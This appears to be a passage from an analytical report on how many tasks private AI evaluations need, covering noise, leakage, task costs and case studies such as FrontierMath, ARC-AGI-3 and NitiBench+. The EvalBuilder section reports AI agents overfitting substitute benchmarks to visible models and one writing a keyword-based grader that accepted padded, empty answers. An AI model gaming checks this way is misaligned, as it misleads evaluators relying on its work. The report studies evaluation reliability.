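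To use the formula, an evaluator needs a value for |F|, the number of tasks that matter. Nobody can count them, because the definition includes tasks that neither the evaluator nor the developer knows about. The number also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the tasks.

Suppose the work that matters consists of 400 subjects, each of which could be tested with a dataset of 100 questions. If a task is a dataset and scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 between datasets, the formula gives one dataset, or 100 questions, per round at a correction rate of 10%. If a task is a single question, |F| is 40,000, and with a standard deviation of 0.5 between questions the formula gives 32 questions. The number of questions differs by a factor of about three depending on how a task is defined, even though the work is the same.

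|F| also controls how quickly the developer changes its mind. In the proof, the starting belief counts for as much as |F| observations, so after one round of 33 tasks the observed frequencies make up only 8% of the new belief. But the theorem as printed describes a starting belief worth a single observation. That would raise the share to 97%, and almost all the protection from a small k would disappear after the first round. Nothing about a real company ties the strength of its initial belief to the number of tasks that matter.

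Real developers probably also learn faster than the proof assumes because they generalize from the tasks they have seen. The belief update treats every task separately, so after seeing ten coding questions, the modelled developer considers an unseen eleventh less likely. A real person would conclude that the evaluator likes coding questions. A small k therefore protects less than the formula suggests, but it is also less necessary than it looks because the harm is exaggerated. There is no reason to expect these opposing errors to cancel.

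The correction rate, ρ, is also hard to measure. An evaluator can count the tasks it replaced this year, but it also needs to know how much of that change filled real gaps. Truong and colleagues leave estimating ρ for real evaluators to future work.

### Using the formula

The formula is more useful for comparing policies than for choosing a value of k. It implies that k should be larger when tasks are noisier, whatever the weight, the correction rate or the number of tasks that matter. It also shows why an evaluator that never corrects its coverage gains little in the long run from keeping rounds small.

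The clearest practical lesson from the formula is that faster correction is valuable. At the best k, the loss is 1 − (1 − σ/√a)². With σ at 0.5, no extra weight on noise and 400 tasks that matter, raising the correction rate from 1% to 10% lowers this loss from 0.44 to 0.15. An evaluator at the 10% rate who tests ten tasks instead of the recommended 3.4 has a loss of 0.23. Correcting ten times as fast therefore reduces the loss by more than this threefold error in k increases it. The exact figures are subject to the formula's weaknesses, but faster correction also reduced long-run misalignment in the simulation, where the evaluator could then test more tasks at the same total cost.

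An evaluator who uses the formula to get a number has to choose a weight on noise, publish it and show how the answer changes with other reasonable weights. Otherwise it is safer to start from the smallest difference between systems that the test needs to detect, and then check whether correction can keep up with the exposure. That depends partly on the cost of new tasks, which the formula leaves out.

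## What new tasks cost, and how cost changes the answer

Faster correction requires more new tasks. The evaluator pays once to write each task, check it and install it in the test system, then pays again each time an AI system attempts it. A task here is one question or one agent assignment, except in HELM, where it is a whole benchmark.

### Writing and checking

Expert-level questions cost hundreds of dollars each. FrontierMath consists of 338 original mathematics problems, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). LessWrong commenter flying buttress reported that job adverts from Epoch AI, apparently for this benchmark, offered $300 to $1,000 per problem, plus a base rate of $2,000 a month for full-time writers.

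At $300 to $1,000 each, 33 new tasks a month cost $9,900 to $33,000 in author payments, and 67 cost $20,100 to $67,000. A single round of 1,740 new tasks, enough to detect a 3-point gap between two systems, would cost $522,000 to $1.74 million.

Agent tasks often take researchers several hours each to create. *AgentSynth* (2025) calculates that the 412 tasks in OSWorld took about 4.4 hours each, or $110 at a graduate student's rate of $25 an hour. Another benchmark it examines took about 17 hours per task. The 130 web research tasks in *Mind2Web 2* (2025) and the scripts that grade the answers took at least 1,000 hours, or nearly eight hours per task.

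Evaluators also compete for good tasks with AI companies, which train models on large numbers of tasks with automatic checks. Barber and Denain, in Epoch AI's newsletter, cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such training environments over the following year. A company with that budget can produce training tasks much faster than most evaluators can replace the tasks in a test.

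Tasks written by paid experts still need checking. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the FrontierMath problems, but in June 2026 Epoch AI released an update that addressed errors in 42% of them, correcting 135 problems and removing 12.

Human baselines add to the cost of checking. The evaluator pays people to attempt the tasks, which shows whether the tasks are solvable and how long they take people. METR, a nonprofit that studies how capable and dangerous AI systems are, relies on these times because it rates AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. In episode 47 of AXRP (2026), a podcast about AI safety, METR's David Rein estimated from memory that the baselines for its main task set had cost at least tens of thousands of dollars, and possibly the low hundreds of thousands. He said creating the tasks was still the most expensive and difficult part.

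Baselines become harder to get as tasks get longer, because the work requires scarcer experts, who charge more and fail more often. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set to 228, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. Other evaluators do without baselines. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) estimated that one human attempt at each of its 110 tasks would cost $4,950, at three hours per task and $15 an hour, and reported no controlled baseline. An evaluator who only wants to rank systems can save this money if they have another way to find broken tasks.

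### Installing

HELM adds only about four new benchmarks a year, which Truong and colleagues take as a sign that the bottleneck is often installing new tasks, not finding them. HELM may instead have rejected many benchmarks as weak or redundant, but other evaluators' experience also suggests that installing tasks takes a lot of work.

An agent task needs a computer set up with the right files, programs and versions. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes SessionFarmer, which turns recordings of programmers working with AI assistants into test tasks. The programmers often used tools that were missing from their projects' lists of required software. SessionFarmer therefore searches the recordings for these tools, builds an environment that contains them, and checks that the project works there without an internet connection.

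Even installed tasks need maintenance. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that testing a model takes about 1,000 runs, six for each task. The runs should take about a day, but the process typically takes at least one to two weeks because the test system breaks, tasks need repairs, and reviewers have to check whether the agent cheated.

Shared software can reduce this work. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL) paper (2026) reports that running tests in parallel on hundreds of virtual machines cut evaluation time from weeks to hours. This helps most with tasks that already fit the system, because someone still has to convert a new task to the right format.

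### Running

HAL's first 21,730 task attempts cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each on average, but some tests cost far more. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of testing one agent on PaperBench, which asks agents to reproduce 20 AI research papers, at about $9,500. That comes to about $475 per task.

The price also depends on the system. A full run of the 77 tasks in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) cost an estimated $285 with the cheapest model and $30,581 with GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest pass rate. For each model, between 83% and 99% of the cost came from tasks it never solved. With Astra, the average cost was $664 for an unsolved task and $101 for a solved one. Tasks that every system fails therefore tend to be the most expensive to run, even though they add nothing to a ranking.

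Repeating runs multiplies the cost. Hugging Face estimates that running everything eight times would have raised HAL's cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. HAL's team has since stopped adding new models and is working on reliability instead.

Repeated attempts are good value, however, when tasks are expensive to write and cheap to run. Suppose a new task costs $500 and an attempt costs $3.26, the median on HAL's software repair tasks. One attempt by each of ten systems then costs about $33. If half of the noise comes from inconsistent answers, the formula by Zhou and colleagues for the best number of repeats gives about four attempts per system. The formula gives only one if an attempt costs $48.40, the average on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0.

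### Adding the cost of new tasks to the formula

Truong and colleagues mention the cost of installing tasks as a natural extension of their model but don't work it out. The calculation below illustrates how this extension could work and is not a published result.

Let A be the number of tasks' worth of coverage the evaluator renews each round, called a in the original formula. Let c be the cost of renewing one task, and let V be the variance of scores between tasks multiplied by the weight on noise. The loss per round is then:

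L = V/k + k/(A + k) + cA

The first term is noise, the second is leakage and the third is spending on renewal. All three use the same scale, on which 1 is the loss of all useful performance, so a cost of 0.001 per task means that renewing one task is as bad as losing 0.1% of useful performance.

For a given k, renewing one more task reduces leakage by about k/(A + k)² and costs c. The evaluator should keep renewing until the two are equal, which happens at:

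A = √(k/c) − k

Putting this value of A back into the loss leaves an expression that depends only on k:

L = V/k + 2√(ck) − ck

The table shows the k that minimizes this when V is 25, which corresponds to pass/fail tasks with a 50% pass rate and a weight of 100 on noise.

| Cost of renewing one task (c) | Tasks tested per round (k) | Tasks renewed per round (A) | Standard error | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
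| 0.0001 | 204 | 1,225 | 3.5 points | 0.39 |
| 0.0002 | 167 | 747 | 3.9 points | 0.48 |
| 0.001 | 112 | 223 | 4.7 points | 0.78 |
| 0.002 | 101 | 124 | 5.0 points | 0.94 |
| 0.0025 | 100 | 100 | 5.0 points | 1.00 |

The cost of new tasks affects renewal much more than it affects test size. When that cost rises 20-fold, from 0.0001 to 0.002, the evaluator should renew about a tenth as many tasks but test half as many. At the best combination, the cost of renewal always equals the loss from noise. In the third row, for example, both are 0.22.

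The last row is the point at which renewal stops being worthwhile. An evaluator who renews nothing has a leakage term of 1 at any k, because developers eventually learn the whole test. It can then test so many tasks that noise almost disappears, which brings the total loss close to 1. Renewal has to do better than that, and it does so only if:

cV < 1/16

Let s be √(ck). At the best k, s³(1 − s) equals cV and the loss is 3s − 2s². That loss is below 1 only when s is less than one half. When s equals one half, cV is 1/16, so with V at 25 the limit on c is 0.0025. When the cost passes this limit, the best k jumps from 100 to as many tasks as the evaluator has, because secrecy then does more harm than good in this model.

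In practice, the cost of running tasks limits k. If running each task costs r on the same scale, an evaluator who renews no tasks should test √(V/r) of them. With V = 25 and r = 0.0001, that is 500 tasks.

### What the limit means in dollars

To use the limit, an evaluator has to put a dollar value on useful performance. When V is 25, renewal is worthwhile if a new task costs less than a quarter of what the evaluator would pay to prevent a one-point loss in one round. At $500 a task, a point has to be worth more than $2,000 per round. If it is worth $5,000, c is 0.001, and renewing 223 tasks costs about $111,000 per round, more than twice what HAL's first 21,730 attempts cost to run.

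The real limit on c is probably lower, because the leakage term overstates the harm. If a developer who knows the whole test can destroy at most a share D of useful performance, the condition becomes cV < D²/16. In the earlier example with eight skills, society lost about 10 points when the developer knew the test perfectly, so D is about 0.1. The limit on c then falls to a hundredth of what it was, and a point would have to be worth $200,000 per round to justify tasks at $500 each.

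Another error, in the other direction, makes renewal look too expensive, because the calculation includes the cost of every renewed task, even those the evaluator never uses. In the first row of the table, the evaluator renews six tasks for every one it tests. If it could choose which tasks to test before writing them, and write only those, it would pay for at most 204 tasks instead of 1,225.

The first two rows are also impossible if only 400 tasks matter, because they require renewing more than 400. At those low costs, the evaluator should renew all 400 every round and test 133.

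### Can AI make new tasks cheaper?

AI has made tasks much cheaper to write. *AgentSynth* reports a cost of about $0.10 to generate a computer-use task. Rejected tasks raise the cost of each usable one. In *EnactToM* (2026), which tests whether agents can reason about what others know, a generated task costs $0.74, but only about one in 13 passes the automatic checks, so each usable task costs $9.70.

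In *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that write research reports, the AI calls used to prepare 144 cases cost $1,610.61, or about $11 per case. The researchers kept the cases from only 48 of 240 starting topics. If the discarded topics cost as much to prepare as the ones they kept, the total was about $56 per case, still far below what Epoch AI offered mathematicians.

These figures leave out people's time. *STAGE-Claw* (2026) used an AI agent to write tasks for personal assistants, and the tasks needed an average of 2.67 rounds of automatic repair. People then checked every accepted task for realism, clear instructions and correct answers. The researchers stopped at 40 tasks because of the cost of building and running them.

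In *EVALBUILDER*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could build whole benchmarks by asking five agents to make cheap substitutes for SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1. Each agent had up to 16 hours to write roughly 50 tasks and a program to score the answers. It could see how seven models had done on the original benchmark and try its new tasks on those models. The researchers then collected fresh answers from the seven models and three others, and counted how often the substitute ranked two models in the same order as the original.

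The ten substitutes agreed with the originals on 41% to 69% of pairs of models. Five did worse than the 50% expected from a random order. Even the best result is only weak evidence that a substitute worked, because a random order of ten models would do at least as well about 8% of the time, and this was the best of ten attempts.

Several agents fitted their benchmarks too closely to the models they could see. DeepSeek-V4-Flash found nine tasks that ranked those models almost correctly, then added 31 on which the models all scored the same. Its final benchmark agreed with SWE-bench Verified on 90% of model pairs during construction. Agreement fell to 55% with fresh answers from the same models, and to 32% for pairs that included a new model. GPT-5.4 wrote a scoring program that checked for keywords and other surface features. The program gave high marks to an answer made of the right keywords,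 an empty function and padding.

This assignment was hard because the agents had to predict results on long agent tasks from answers to much shorter ones. Each agent also made only one attempt per benchmark, and stronger models such as GPT-6 Astra were not among the builders. AI-written tasks could therefore still be useful, but the results show that an evaluator should test a new benchmark on models its author never saw.

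Weak tasks can cancel the savings. Six of the ten substitutes shrank the differences between models by more than half, and one shrank them to about a fifth of their original size. If the noise per task stays the same, finding a gap a fifth as large takes 25 times as many tasks, which multiplies V in the cost formula by 25. Even if each task costs a tenth as much, cV rises by a factor of 2.5, which could push the evaluator over the limit.

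### Generated puzzles and recorded work

A task generator can avoid errors in its answer key by starting from the solution. *EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) describes a program that invents a small logical world, in which, for example, each crate belongs to a particular merchant, and derives clues from it. A solver then proves that only one world fits the clues, and that removing any clue would allow a second. The program hides the clues in invented letters, receipts and logbooks. The model being tested has to work out what the puzzle is, solve it and take the action that the documents require.

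Eisner tested 25 AI models on 600 puzzles and checked the scoring with two simple programs. The program with perfect information scored 100%, and the one that just copied the text scored zero. Excluding models with many blocked or failed attempts, success rates ranged from about 4% to 80% when the puzzles didn't state the question. The test therefore separated models much better than most of the EvalBuilder substitutes.

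The proofs show that each puzzle has one answer, but they don't show that solving it matters to anyone. The puzzles are all in English and use five settings, and Eisner has no results from people to show how hard they are. He warns that a company could train on the public generator and learn its patterns. A new seed doesn't change the kind of puzzle, so it adds nothing to A.

Automatic checks can also miss practical problems. Claude Fable 5.1's content filter blocked 585 of the model's 600 attempts. The model did very well on the few puzzles it received, but it would have ranked last if the blocked attempts had counted as failures.

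SessionFarmer starts from real work, so its tasks are more likely to cover what users need. It produced 242 tasks from 5,851 public recordings. Lu and colleagues also ran it on a company's private recordings and asked four of the company's engineers to review 28 of the resulting tasks. In 95% of reviews, the engineers agreed that the system had correctly identified where a piece of work began and ended. They accepted the task description in every review that reached that step.

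The automatic tests were less reliable than the descriptions. Lu and colleagues examined 30 public tasks whose tests the system had revised, using another AI model to judge which solutions were correct. For solutions by GPT-5.6 Terra, the revisions reduced the share of correct solutions rejected from 68% to 34%, but raised the share of wrong solutions accepted from 8% to 24%. By the same method, SWE-Bench Pro's official tests rejected 33% of correct solutions and accepted 40% of wrong ones, so the AI-written tests were not unusually bad.

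A task taken from recorded work is harder to keep secret than a newly written one. The programmers were already using AI assistants, so the companies running those assistants may have received both the problem and its solution before the evaluator turned them into a test.

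## How private leaderboards set their sizes

Operators of hidden tests rarely calculate how many tasks they need. Most choose a number they can afford to write or run, and several publish a number without explaining it. A task here is one question or one agent assignment. Standard errors assume pass/fail tasks and a 50% pass rate unless stated otherwise.

### 500 Thai court cases

*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026), a benchmark of Thai law, comes with a fuller explanation than most. Its 1,670 tasks are based on the decisions of three Thai courts. In each task, the model being tested gets the facts of a case and must give the verdict, the reasoning and the sections of law that apply. Three AI models grade every answer from 0 to 10, using the Thai bar examination's marking scheme, and the middle grade counts.

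The hidden test set has 500 tasks, with 29 or 30 from each of 17 areas of law. Another 498, chosen in the same way, are public. The remaining 672 are held in reserve to replace the test set if it leaks. Otherwise, the operators have no schedule for replacing tasks, and a model joins the leaderboard only when they run it.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues chose a smaller test set because running all 1,670 tasks three times would cost too much to repeat for every new model. At their prices, Claude Fable 5.2 with a search tool costs $1.74 per task, so one pass through the test set costs about $870, while three passes through the full benchmark would cost about $8,700. Cost explains why the test set is small, but not why it has this size rather than 400 or 600 tasks.

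They then checked how closely scores on the 500 tasks matched scores on the full benchmark. For 13 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, they report that the two scores were within 0.07 points of each other. (Two of the published pairs differ by 0.08, perhaps because of rounding.) The test set makes up 30% of the full benchmark, however, and this overlap pulls the two scores together. Comparing the hidden and public sets is fairer because they share no tasks. Those scores differed by 0.05 points on average and 0.16 at most. But all 13 models answered the same tasks, so their agreement is closer to the result of one lucky draw of tasks than to 13 independent confirmations. The check included none of the leading commercial models.

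With 500 pass/fail tasks, the standard error would be 2.2 percentage points, or 0.22 on the ten-point scale. Partial credit makes it smaller. If scores vary from task to task with a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error is 0.09. The 2-point figure is a guess, but it fits the small differences between the hidden and public sets. If two models' scores also have a correlation of 0.5, the test reliably detects a gap of about 0.25 points.

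Claude Fable 5.1 leads the ranking with 7.78. Gemini 4 Carbon has 7.68, the next three models have between 7.53 and 7.55, and GPT-6.1 Sol is sixth with 7.28. On those assumptions, 500 tasks are enough to separate first place from sixth, but first and second are only about one standard error apart. Confirming a 0.10-point lead would take about 3,100 tasks, nearly twice as many as the benchmark contains.

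Scores for single areas of law are much noisier. Akarajaradwong and colleagues advise readers interested in one area to use its score instead of the overall score. But with about 29 tasks in each area and the same standard deviation of 2 points, chance alone would produce a range of about 1.3 points across the 17 areas for a model that was equally good at all of them. Claude Fable 5.1's scores run from 7.16 to 8.17, a range of 1.01 points, so chance could explain the differences between them.

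### ARC Prize's 55 games

ARC Prize has moved most of its tasks out of public view. Its first test, ARC-AGI-1, had 800 public tasks. It also had 100 semi-private ones for models behind commercial APIs and 100 fully private ones for systems that the organisers could run themselves, according to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024). ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private.

In their technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the organisers explain why the public set has only 25 games. They believe that developers, deliberately or not, had trained models on huge numbers of tasks resembling the public examples of the earlier tests. As evidence, they quote the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which used the same numbers for colours as ARC tasks do (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor the numbering. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 therefore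 use mostly different mechanics from the public ones. The report gives no calculation for the 55 games in each hidden set.

A set of 55 has a standard error of 6.7 points, compared with 5.0 for ARC-AGI-1's 100 tasks and 4.6 for ARC-AGI-2's 120. ARC-AGI-3 gives partial credit for finishing levels and for using few moves, which should reduce the noise, but results can still be close to all-or-nothing. With a scaffold that researchers built for a few of the public games, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game and zero on another.

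The first published scores were too low to rank the models. Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok-4.20 0.10%. A model gains 0.12 percentage points overall by finishing only the first and easiest level of one game as efficiently as a good human player. The gap between first and second place was smaller than that, at 0.10 points.

By September 2026 scores were much higher. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on the semi-private games when it could carry forward only its own written notes, and 99.9% when it could also use OpenAI's tools for preserving its reasoning between moves. Sampling noise can't explain that 37-point difference, but it could explain much of the difference between Astra's three highest reasoning settings in the notes-only condition, which scored 62.7%, 59.3% and 54.8%. Adding more games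 of the same kind would not make the 99.9% result more useful.

Money limits how much testing each game gets. ARC Prize's policy allows one run per configuration and caps it at $10,000, but Astra's listed runs cost between $17,332 and $49,791. The run that scored 62.7% cost $26,098, or about $475 per game. At that rate, the cap would have covered only 21 games, and the standard error would have risen to 11 points. Testing the games on people cost much less. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize paid them about $12.78 per game attempted, before small bonuses.

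ARC Prize also compares public and semi-private scores before it accepts a result from an outside team. The two must agree within 10 points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 points on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 points on ARC-AGI-3. The limit for ARC-AGI-2 is smaller than the noise. If the 120 semi-private tasks behaved like a random sample, a legitimate system with a true pass rate of 50% would miss the 3-point limit about half the time, even if its public score were exact. Carefully matching the difficulty of the two sets would make such misses less frequent, though a system could still happen to do better on one set.

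Small sets also make difficulty hard to judge in advance. The April technical report describes ARC-AGI-3's public games as materially easier than the private ones. In its current policy, ARC Prize describes the public games as harder than the semi-private set and expects semi-private scores to be higher. ARC Prize also treats a narrowing gap between public and semi-private scores as a possible sign that the hidden tasks have leaked. That works when the public tasks are easier, but if semi-private scores are already higher, a leak would widen the gap.

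### What FrontierMath's holdout could detect

FrontierMath's size comes from a contract under which OpenAI commissioned 300 mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. OpenAI owns the problems. After criticism that it hadn't been open about this arrangement, Epoch AI announced in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it would withhold the solutions to 50 problems from OpenAI. It gives no reason for choosing 50. OpenAI later paid for a harder set, called Tier 4.

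After corrections in June 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 295 problems in the main set and 43 in Tier 4. Twelve of these are public, which leaves 285 and 41 for scoring. Scores on these two sets have standard errors of 3.0 and 7.8 points. Tier 4 is so small that a few problems can decide a record. In early 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro took the Tier 4 record by solving 18 of the 48 problems then in the set, three more than the previous record holder, GPT-5.2 Pro. Even if GPT-5.4 Pro solved every problem that GPT-5.2 Pro had, a lead of three could easily be due to chance.

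The holdout is there to show whether OpenAI's models benefit from OpenAI's access. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 problems then in the main set, while Epoch AI withheld the other 53. In Tier 4, OpenAI had 28 problems with their solutions, and Epoch AI withheld 20 completely. GPT-5.4 Pro's results went in opposite directions:

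| Set | OpenAI had the solutions | Solutions withheld | Smallest gap detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main set | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 | 21 points |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 | 41 points |

Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. That result rules out little, as the last column, calculated for pass rates near 50%, shows. In earlier measurements, models that had probably trained on test material had advantages of 16 or 17 points. A 16-point advantage in the main set would be statistically significant only slightly more than half the time.

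The Tier 4 result also suggests that the withheld problems may be easier, which could hide a real benefit from access. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had shown the same pattern, solving 5 of the 28 problems OpenAI had and 10 of the 20 it didn't. An exact test puts the probability of so large a difference arising by chance at about 3%. Epoch AI could check by looking at how other companies' models do on the same two groups. If those models also did 30 points better on the withheld problems, the difference would not show whether OpenAI's access helped.

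By late 2026 the question mattered much less in practice. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% for the model on Tier 4, which leaves about one problem unsolved.

### LiveBench and Scale AI

LiveBench relies more on replacing questions than on keeping them secret. Its November 2024 release had about 1,000 questions, and the maintainers published all but the newest 300. The standard error of a score is 1.6 points on the full set and 2.9 on the withheld part. If two systems disagree on one question in five, the full set reliably detects a gap of about 4 points. The maintainers replace questions gradually and aim to renew the whole set every six months.

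Scale AI discloses much less about its private SEAL leaderboards. According to Truong and colleagues, SEAL's datasets and scoring thresholds are undisclosed and its updates are irregular. Without the number of tasks, a reader can't calculate a standard error or tell how quickly repeated use is making a set less useful. Keeping the number secret protects very little, since any developer whose model is tested can count the questions sent to it.

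SWE-bench Pro, Scale AI's software repair benchmark, is more open. At its launch in 2025 it had 731 public tasks, 276 from companies' private code and 858 that Scale AI held back to check for overfitting later. A score on the 276 commercial tasks has a standard error of 3.0 points if the tasks are independent. But they come from only 18 codebases, and the weak correlation that Qiu measured between tasks from the same repository in SWE-bench Verified would raise the standard error to about 3.8 points.

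Either figure is small compared with the errors in the tasks themselves. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken, so a precise score could still be badly wrong. Scale AI could reduce the sampling noise to 1.7 points by testing all 858 reserved tasks, but if those tasks have the same faults, the result would be no more trustworthy.

### Where the numbers come from

The table gives the number of tasks a tested system receives and the basis for that number.

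| Test | Tasks per round | Standard error | Replacement | Basis of the size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NitiBench+ | 500 | 2.2 points | Reserve of 672, after a leak | Running cost |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 120 | 4.6 points | New version roughly yearly | Unexplained |
| ARC-AGI-3, semi-private | 55 | 6.7 points | New version roughly yearly | Unexplained |
| FrontierMath, main set | 285 | 3.0 points | No schedule | OpenAI's commission |
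| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | 41 | 7.8 points | No schedule | OpenAI's commission |
| LiveBench, November 2024 | About 1,000 | 1.6 points | Every six months | Unexplained |
| SWE-bench Pro, commercial | 276 | 3.0 to 3.8 points | No schedule | Probably supply of private code |
| SEAL | Undisclosed | Unknown | Irregular | Undisclosed |

None of these sizes comes from a published calculation of how small a difference the test should detect. NitiBench+ comes closest, because its operators checked the chosen size against a larger one. The formula in *Strategic Evaluation* doesn't appear to have influenced any of the sizes either. Every operator whose numbers are known gives each system all or nearly all of the hidden set, instead of drawing a fresh sample each round.

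### Exposure runs ahead of replacement

If every round uses the whole set, a developer has received every task after its first round. Models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were tested on ARC-AGI-3 in time for its launch on 25 March 2026, so the four companies' servers had processed all 55 semi-private games by that day. GPT-6 Astra alone has twelve listed runs, covering six reasoning settings under each of two conditions, and each run sent OpenAI the same 55 games. Replacing all 55 once a year means making an average of fewer than five new games a month.

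ARC Prize protects its tasks mainly by having developers agree not to keep the data. It also requires commercial APIs on its main leaderboard to belong to companies with more than $10 million in monthly revenue, on the theory that such companies have to satisfy customers and can't build a model just for one test. It warns developers not to treat the test as a development tool. For the private games it releases only overall scores, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3* notes. This reveals less about the games, but it means outsiders can't compare two models game by game, which would give a more precise result.

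The yearly schedule is also recent. ARC-AGI-1 appeared in 2019, ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 a year later. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 then rose from below 1% to 99.9% in about six months, so even with a yearly schedule, the organisers had a solved test for part of the year.

NitiBench+ has sent its 500 hidden test questions to the developers of 13 of its 33 ranked models, because those models are available only through their developers' APIs. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have probably received the answers too, since the three AI judges are their commercial models and a judge needs the court's verdict to decide whether an answer matches it. Anthropic's models also helped to build the benchmark. Claude Opus 5 screened the court decisions, and Claude Fable 5 extracted the questions and answers from them. Nothing indicates that any company trained on this material, but its secrecy depends on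 how the companies handle API data.

The reserve of 672 tasks is large enough in total to replace 500 leaked ones, but it has too few in some areas of law. Securities and finance, the smallest area, has only 56 tasks. The test set uses at least 29 of them, which leaves no more than 27 for the public set and the reserve together. A replacement with 29 tasks in every area would therefore require writing new ones. Traffic law, with 63 tasks, would also run short. The overall score gives all 17 areas equal weight, so the operators would have to accept much noisier scores in those two areas or draw new tasks from the courts' archives. The archives have plenty of material, since the operators examined more than 150,000 decisions, but people have to review every new task.

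FrontierMath does not regularly replace its problems. The June 2026 corrections made the answers more reliable but gave developers no unfamiliar problems. Even the withheld Tier 4 problems have passed through OpenAI's servers, because evaluators entered them by hand on the ChatGPT website when GPT-5.2 Pro kept timing out in Epoch AI's test software. The solutions stayed with Epoch AI.

LiveBench replaces tasks faster than any other operator with a stated schedule. If its maintainers replace a sixth of 1,000 questions each month, a developer tested the month before will find about 167 questions new and 833 familiar. If training on the familiar questions raised the developer's score on them by 15 points, its overall score would be inflated by 12.5 points. Scoring only the new questions would remove that advantage but raise the standard error from 1.6 points to 3.9. Publishing both scores would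 add no running cost and would reveal developers who scored much higher on the old questions.

Epoch AI has since tried a design that needs no hidden answers. FrontierMath Erdős, announced on 1 September 2026 according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, consists of 68 problems that were unsolved when Epoch AI chose them. The problems can be public because there were no solutions to leak. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and three days, so a full round costs at most $20,400 per model. A score on 68 problems has a standard error of 6.1 points.

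The supply of useful problems shrinks as solutions are published. By late October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, by Epoch AI's count. Every model tested by then had training data that ended before the first of those solutions appeared, so the solutions had not contaminated the scores. Once newer models have trained on the published solutions, Epoch AI will have to drop those problems from comparisons or mark them as known. The number of useful problems will then depend on how fast mathematics advances, which evaluators cannot control.

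## How evaluators of deployed systems set their sizes

Private leaderboards mostly rank systems. Other evaluators' results help companies decide whether to release a system, customers whether to buy it and governments whether to restrict it, and those decisions often depend on its failure rate. A task here is one prompt, scenario or agent assignment, except in one NIST programme where it is a whole dataset.

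### Showing that a failure is rare

Suppose a hospital will buy a chatbot only if it gives dangerous advice on fewer than 1% of questions. An evaluator draws n questions at random, and the chatbot answers all of them safely. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

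upper bound ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table gives the exact bounds.

| Tasks without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 12,000 | 0.025% |

The hospital's limit is 1%, so 300 answers without a failure only just meet it. A chatbot that fails on exactly 1% of questions would still answer 300 without a failure about one time in 20. One failure in the 300 would raise the upper bound to about 1.6%.

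A good chatbot can also miss the target by chance. If its true failure rate is 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of answering 300 questions without a failure. A test with about an 80% chance of showing that this chatbot's failure rate is below 1% needs about 2,000 questions and allows up to 12 failures.

Ranking two systems by their rare failures takes even more tasks, because both systems pass nearly all of them. Telling a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.5% takes about 4,700 tasks by the earlier formula for paired comparisons, if the two systems' failures are unrelated. An evaluator who ranks systems can save money by dropping tasks that every system passes, but one who estimates a failure rate has to keep them because they are part of what users ask.

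The rule of three also requires independent trials. Asking ten questions 30 times each gives 300 trials, but if the failure depends on the question, it could still affect up to 26% of similar questions even when all ten show no failures. Leakage also weakens the bound. If the developer has already seen half of a 300-question test and fixed the system's answers to those questions, only the other 150 count as evidence, and the bound doubles from 1% to 2%.

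### AILuminate's 12,000 hidden prompts

The industry consortium MLCommons has the largest hidden set among these evaluators. Its AILuminate benchmark tests whether chatbots respond safely to prompts in 12 categories of hazard, and MLCommons wants it to inform purchasers, standards bodies and policymakers. Each language has 12,000 practice prompts and 12,000 hidden prompts for the official test. MLCommons says that the practice prompts provide transparency and help developers improve their systems, and that the hidden ones help prevent overfitting.

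A group of AI models judges each answer. The grade depends on how the number of unsafe answers compares with the numbers from several openly available reference models with at most 15 billion parameters.

With 12,000 prompts, sampling noise hardly affects the overall grade. A system that answers 1% of prompts unsafely would give about 120 unsafe answers, and the 95% interval for its rate would be about 0.8% to 1.2%. If a reference model also gave 120, the ratio of their rates would be 1, with an interval of about 0.8 to 1.3.

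Grades for single hazards are much less certain. If the 12,000 prompts are split equally among the 12 categories, each has 1,000, and the same system would give about ten unsafe answers in each. A measured ratio of 1 in one category would then be compatible with a true ratio anywhere from 0.4 to 2.4.

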